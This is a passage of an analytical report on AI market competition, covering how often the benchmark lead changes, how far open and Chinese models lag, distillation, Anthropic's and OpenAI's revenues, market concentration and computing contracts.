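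If a dominant developer is fragile, its failure could also do more harm than the failure of one developer among many. When one of ten comparable developers collapses, the others can supply its customers and help contain whatever went wrong. But nobody would have a similarly capable system to replace a sole developer's AI, even if hospitals, power companies and armies had come to depend on it. A single developer may therefore come to dominate and still be unstable, in which case people could suffer first from its power and then from its breakdown.

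## How close the leading developers are, and how concentrated the market is

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The lead then changed hands 17 times by the middle of 2026, and the median model held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, at a little over three months.

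The best score rose by 14 to 15 points a year, which comes to about 34 points over that period, or two points per change of lead. By the rough conversion between the index and METR's chart, a typical new leader could complete tasks about a third longer than the previous leader could.

### A steady lead behind the changes

The developer at the top of the index can change often even if one developer is always ahead. Suppose one developer is always a month ahead of its only rival. Each releases its best model every four months, and the rival's releases fall midway between the leader's. When the rival releases a model, it is as good as the leader's internal model was a month earlier. But the leader's newest public model is two months old, so the rival goes to the top of the index. The leader retakes the top position with its next release two months later, so the position changes six times a year.

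A follower can take the lead in this way only if it is behind by less than the time since the leader's last release. A rival six months or more behind would rarely have reached the top, so the 17 changes are evidence against a steady lead of that length among public models, but they are compatible with one of several weeks. Epoch AI measures the time at the top for each model rather than each company, so a company that overtakes its own model may stay on top for longer than seven weeks.

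### Open and Chinese models

Most developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, are well behind the frontier. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 index points. Its earlier estimates were three months and 7 points.

The four-month lag and the 8-point gap between open and closed models measure different things. The lag is the time since a closed model first reached the open model's present score. Closed models often jump well past that score when they reach it, which is why the gap is larger than the frontier's average gain over four months. A leader's advantage depends on how long followers will take to reach its present level. If open models improve at the frontier's average pace, they will take about six and a half months to gain the 8 points.

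*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) shows the same difference on another index, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. In June 2026, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 51, matching GPT-5.4, a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had already scored 60, and nobody could yet measure how long an open model would take to reach that score.

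The lag also depends on the ability tested. In October 2026, the best open model on the cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index was Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3, which scored about as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Open models were also about seven months behind on questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The cybersecurity lag matters more for the question of dominance, because a developer with a lead in hacking might use it against its rivals.

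Public benchmarks may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public benchmarks with results on private ones, whose questions developers can't train for. It finds much the same trend on both, but the public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that correction applied to Epoch AI's estimate, the estimate would rise from four months to seven or eight. The correction may be too large, though. To keep their questions secret, some testers run Chinese models through outside companies that promise not to store data, and a model can perform worse there than on its developer's own service.

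Z.ai's results are the best evidence available here of how far Chinese developers lag, but they cover only what one company has chosen to publish. Other Chinese developers may have better models that they have not released.

Open models used to trail closed ones by much longer than they do now. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4's ability, which Meta did with its largest Llama 3 model. After OpenAI introduced reasoning models in September 2024, the first very capable open one, DeepSeek-R1, followed within four months. The lag has remained a matter of months since then, but Epoch AI's two estimates show no sign that it is still shrinking.

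### How followers keep up

DeepSeek-R1 made it easier for others to catch up. Its developer released the trained model with a description of the training method, so other companies could copy the method or build on the model. Starting from an open model saves a company most of the cost of pretraining, so it pays mainly for the further training that adapts the model to its own purpose.

People carry methods between companies too. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Meta set up a new laboratory in 2025 largely by hiring from its competitors. Anthropic's workforce grew by about 170 percent in the year to September 2026, to about 5,300, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), so at least 63 percent of its staff had been there less than a year. Some of these newer employees presumably already knew other developers' methods, and any of them could take what they learned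 at Anthropic to another company.

A follower can also use distillation to learn from the leader's model without knowing how the leader built it. The follower sends the model many questions and trains its own model to reproduce the answers. This is cheap and quick, but it works best for abilities that are visible in the answers, and the follower still needs its own research to get ahead of the model it copies.

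In distillation, the follower pays the leader for help in catching up. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that Anthropic has been trying to limit the practice but has not disclosed how much revenue it brings in. Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026) reports the company's estimate that 5 to 7 percent of this year's revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. Applied to the first nine months of 2026, that would be $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. The rules forbid many other things, so distillation may account for only a small part of this revenue. A leader that stopped selling to suspected copiers would still lose some income.

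Trailing developers can rent computing power from the same cloud companies that supply the leader. A new developer can therefore start without building data centres, but it has to outbid customers who are growing faster.

By these routes, today's best abilities become widely available fairly soon. In 2025 the best open models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Epoch AI infers that a company cannot keep a market advantage by staying at a fixed level of ability, and must either keep improving its models or offer something else, such as better connections to customers' software.

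### What unreleased models could hide

All these lags are between public models. The actual lead is longer only if the leader withholds its models for longer than its followers do. A model can have large effects while few people can use it. For example, when Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself, selected partners had already been using it to find and fix them.

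Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than three and a half times the highest monthly total before Mythos. Some of the increase may have come from other models, or from engineers who searched harder after the announcement. But if Mythos caused much of it, a company with a withheld model could have found many ways into other companies' computers before those companies knew such a model existed. In this case the company told its partners about the flaws. If it had kept them secret, outsiders would have seen no change in the index and no rise in disclosures.

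The public record therefore gives a better picture of competition for customers than of which developer could do most harm to the others.

### Revenue

Anthropic was a much smaller business than OpenAI in 2025 and is now the larger of the two. The table gives quarterly revenue in billions of dollars:

| | July–September 2025 | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.4 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
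| OpenAI | about 3.5 | about 6.7 | about 10 |
| Anthropic's share of the two | 29 percent | 63 percent | 63 percent |

The table's figures for Anthropic are more reliable than those for OpenAI. Anthropic's come from the prospectus for its stock-market listing, which it amended on 2 November to add the third quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). US companies are legally liable for what they state in such a filing, although single-quarter results are not normally audited. OpenAI has published no comparable accounts. Its $10 billion figure comes from an unnamed person who knew what the company had told investors (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*). The earlier OpenAI figures are calculated from the growth rates in that article.

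The Straits Times also notes that the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently. If a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud company that keeps $20, one developer might record $100 in revenue and $20 in costs, while another might record $80 in revenue. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If they kept a fifth of it, and Anthropic had counted the full price, subtracting their share would lower its third-quarter revenue to about $15.3 billion. That would still be one and a half times OpenAI's revenue, so this difference alone wouldn't put OpenAI ahead.

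Developers often quote annualised revenue instead, but it is harder to interpret and a poor basis for ranking companies. OpenAI calculates it by adding revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (Hindustan Times, 2026), a reprinted Wall Street Journal report. By this measure OpenAI ended September at close to $50 billion. Four times its third-quarter revenue is only $40 billion. The annualised figure is higher because it reflects sales at the end of the quarter, after they had grown. *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) puts an earlier version of the figure at about $70 billion and attributes the reduction of about $20 billion partly to a change in accounting.

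Momentum has shifted several times within the year. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144 percent to 47 percent in the third quarter, while OpenAI's rose to nearly 50 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue was then flat in October and November and ended nearly 20 percent below the company's internal forecast. The Journal's sources for these figures blamed a weak reception for OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2, after a successful launch of GPT-6 in September. Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger cited earlier as thezvi, similarly thinks Anthropic's growth slowed after a period when its models compared poorly with others. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he expects that growth to have picked up again in the fourth quarter.

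If these explanations are right, customers respond to the quality of models within months, as they would if switching were easy. But they may mostly keep their old supplier and send only their new spending elsewhere, and it's impossible to tell which from total revenue.

OpenAI is losing far more money than Anthropic. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's operating loss reached $10.9 billion in the third quarter, compared with $567 million at Anthropic. But OpenAI also reported having more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. If it can spend all of that, it could cover losses at this rate for about three years. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on the same date. Neither company is about to run out of money unless its commitments to buy computing come due faster than its sales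 grow.

### Customers and prices

More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, as did over 30 percent of the Global 2000, a list of large companies. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) takes these figures from the prospectus. They show how widely big companies have adopted Claude, but they are not market shares. A company can buy from several developers, so the percentages for different developers can add up to more than 100.

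Anthropic's dependence on cloud marketplaces is indirect evidence that customers can easily switch between developers' models. The marketplaces offer models from several developers, and a company that already buys one model there can try another without finding a new supplier. The marketplaces' owners also compete with Anthropic for users, so they have no reason to encourage customers to stay with Anthropic.

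But some of Anthropic's customers are becoming harder to win away. Financial Express reports that among those who spent at least $100,000 in a year, the share using both Anthropic's own applications and its platform for building Claude into other software rose from about 30 percent at the end of 2025 to more than 50 percent. A company that has trained its staff on one product and built the other into its software has more to replace if it switches. Existing customers also spent about nine times as much as a year earlier, after allowing for those who cut back. However, spending on AI was rising quickly, so they may also have been buying more from competitors.

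Large customers have some power over AI developers. Anthropic's top five customers accounted for about 25 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or an average of $1.7 billion each. Losing one of average size would reduce its revenue by about 5 percent.

Competition has already lowered prices. Anthropic reported that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. At the same usage, third-quarter revenue would have been about 3.5 percent higher without these cuts and discounts. OpenAI has also cut prices aggressively, and in October it introduced GPT-6.1 Terra at half the price of two of its other models. A company that could ignore its rivals would have little reason to cut prices, although a well-funded developer might also do so to drive out weaker rivals. OpenAI's large losses fit either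 explanation.

OpenAI's strength is its large number of users. PYMNTS reports that about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5 percent of its weekly users, which implies almost 1.2 billion weekly users. Anthropic got ahead mainly by selling to businesses, especially by selling them tools for programmers. Businesses provided just over half of OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter, or about $5 billion. If we assume, for illustration, that businesses provided 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue, then Anthropic had about 73 percent of the two companies' combined business sales.

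### A concentrated market without a winner

Suppose two developers have annual revenues of $70 billion and $65 billion and are the only sellers. Their market shares are about 52 and 48 percent, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is

51.9² + 48.1² ≈ 5,007.

That is almost three times the level at which US authorities call a market highly concentrated, but neither firm dominates the other. The lowest possible index for a market with two sellers is 5,000, when their shares are equal.

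If the first firm reduces its revenue figure to $50 billion, as OpenAI did with its annualised figure, it becomes the smaller of the two, but the index rises only from 5,007 to 5,085. The index does not show which firm has the larger share or how often that changes. On the quarterly figures above, the index for OpenAI and Anthropic alone fell from about 5,900 to 5,330 in a year when the smaller firm overtook the larger.

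These calculations overstate concentration because they leave out all other sellers, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers. Google is hard to add because much of its AI earns money inside its search engine, office software and cloud services. If the firms with revenues of 70 and 65 together had 60 percent of the market and many tiny sellers had the rest, the index would be about 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market. If the rest included a few large sellers, the index would be higher. The market is therefore highly concentrated if OpenAI and Anthropic together have more than about 60 percent of it, and it may be even if they have less.

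Market shares can also change faster than a yearly average shows. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* described Anthropic as the leader but warned that its lead "could be fleeting", since Google planned to raise $80 billion to expand its own AI business. Anthropic was still ahead in sales six months later, but that is too short a time to show that it will stay ahead.

### Who owns the computing

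Anthropic may lead in sales, but it rents much of its computing from competitors. It has committed to spending about $895.4 billion on purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. Of that, $69.8 billion is due within 12 months, and some commitments run as far as 2045. According to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), its named suppliers are Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceXAI, Broadcom, Nscale and Lambda, whose contracts total roughly $637 billion. Anthropic expects to spend up to $114.5 billion with Google through 2033, and up to $120.5 billion on computing from Nvidia and SpaceXAI, which makes the rival model Grok.

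Financial ties between AI companies make it hard to say who is winning. Google develops models that compete with Anthropic's, but it also collects rent from Anthropic and gains when Anthropic's shares rise. At the listing price of $83 a share, Google and Amazon each owned more than $100 billion of Anthropic's stock, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and TSMC bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the listing.

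Owning shares does not give these companies control. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the vote, and a separate trust elects four of its seven directors. Suppliers still have influence, because a developer that can't renew its contracts can't serve its customers. Anthropic has partly protected itself by buying from several suppliers. But in 2026 demand exceeded the capacity covered by its long-term contracts, and it had to buy more computing at short notice at significantly higher prices. Asianet Newsable reports that $5 billion of such capacity was a main cause of Anthropic's third-quarter loss.

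The company plans to replace this with cheaper long-term capacity, much of it in its own dedicated infrastructure. If it succeeds, its suppliers will have less influence over it. OpenAI has promised to spend around $750 billion on computing by the end of the decade, and Oracle and Nvidia depend on it as a major customer. Such large contracts could also shut out smaller developers, because chips reserved for one customer aren't available to others.

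Most of these sums are promises. A developer whose sales disappoint might renegotiate or default, and the cloud companies would then have spare chips to rent to others. A company would keep any computing capacity it owns outright.

### What competition authorities have found

In January 2025 staff of the US Federal Trade Commission reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had gained equity, a share of revenue and some rights to be consulted or to limit what the developers did. The developers had agreed to spend a large part of the investment on the cloud companies' computing services. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for other developers to obtain computing and skilled engineers, make it difficult for OpenAI and Anthropic to change cloud provider, and give the cloud companies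 sensitive information that their competitors lacked. They didn't conclude that anyone had broken the law.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority had counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia by April 2024. It then examined three partnerships and decided that none qualified for a merger investigation. It concluded that Microsoft could influence OpenAI but had not taken control of it, that Google had not gained enough influence over Anthropic, and that Amazon's deal with Anthropic did not meet the authority's size thresholds. The decisions were about whether merger law applied, so they do not establish that the partnerships were good for competition.

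The French competition authority warned in June 2024 that developers depended on CUDA, the software that programmers use to run AI on Nvidia's chips. Code written for CUDA doesn't run directly on other companies' chips, so a developer that changes supplier has to rewrite some of it. The authority was also uneasy about Nvidia's investments in cloud companies that buy its chips, such as CoreWeave. When chips are scarce, a supplier with that much influence could decide which developers grow. Google's use of its own chips limits this power, as does Anthropic's use of chips from Google and Amazon.

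The authorities reached these findings when the sums were much smaller. They identified a risk that a few cloud and chip companies could collect much of the profit and decide who gets computing power, while the technical lead kept passing among several developers. That differs from the risk of one AI developer becoming dominant.

### Why today's turnover could end

The strongest evidence against a single leader so far is that different companies lead on different measures. Anthropic sells more to businesses, OpenAI has far more users, Google owns computing capacity and a large stake in Anthropic, and the best public model seldom stays the best for more than a few months. A developer on its way to dominance would probably lead on most of these measures, and by a growing margin. Anthropic came closest in the first half of 2026, when its revenue overtook OpenAI's, but its share of the two companies'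 combined sales then stopped rising.

All of this happened while people still led most AI research and developers sold most of their best models. Followers would find it harder to copy a leader whose AIs did its research and whose best models stayed off the market. A company that withheld its models would give up a great deal of revenue, which is a good reason to expect companies to keep selling them. That reason weakens if a company can earn more by using its models than by selling them.

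As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus, the company's core plan is to complete the loop in which AI builds better AI, and it warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Companies list many possible risks in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence that Anthropic would lose. The warning does show that Anthropic, the company with the highest sales, isn't telling investors that its current customers and contracts will keep it ahead.

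Long leads can occur, as when GPT-4 led for a year because it was an unusually large improvement that others took that long to match. METR's time horizon now doubles about every four months, so a developer that was again a year ahead could complete tasks eight times as long as its nearest rival could. The lead has changed seventeen times since then, which makes such a jump look uncommon, but all of those changes came in a period when no developer made an improvement that the others couldn't soon match.
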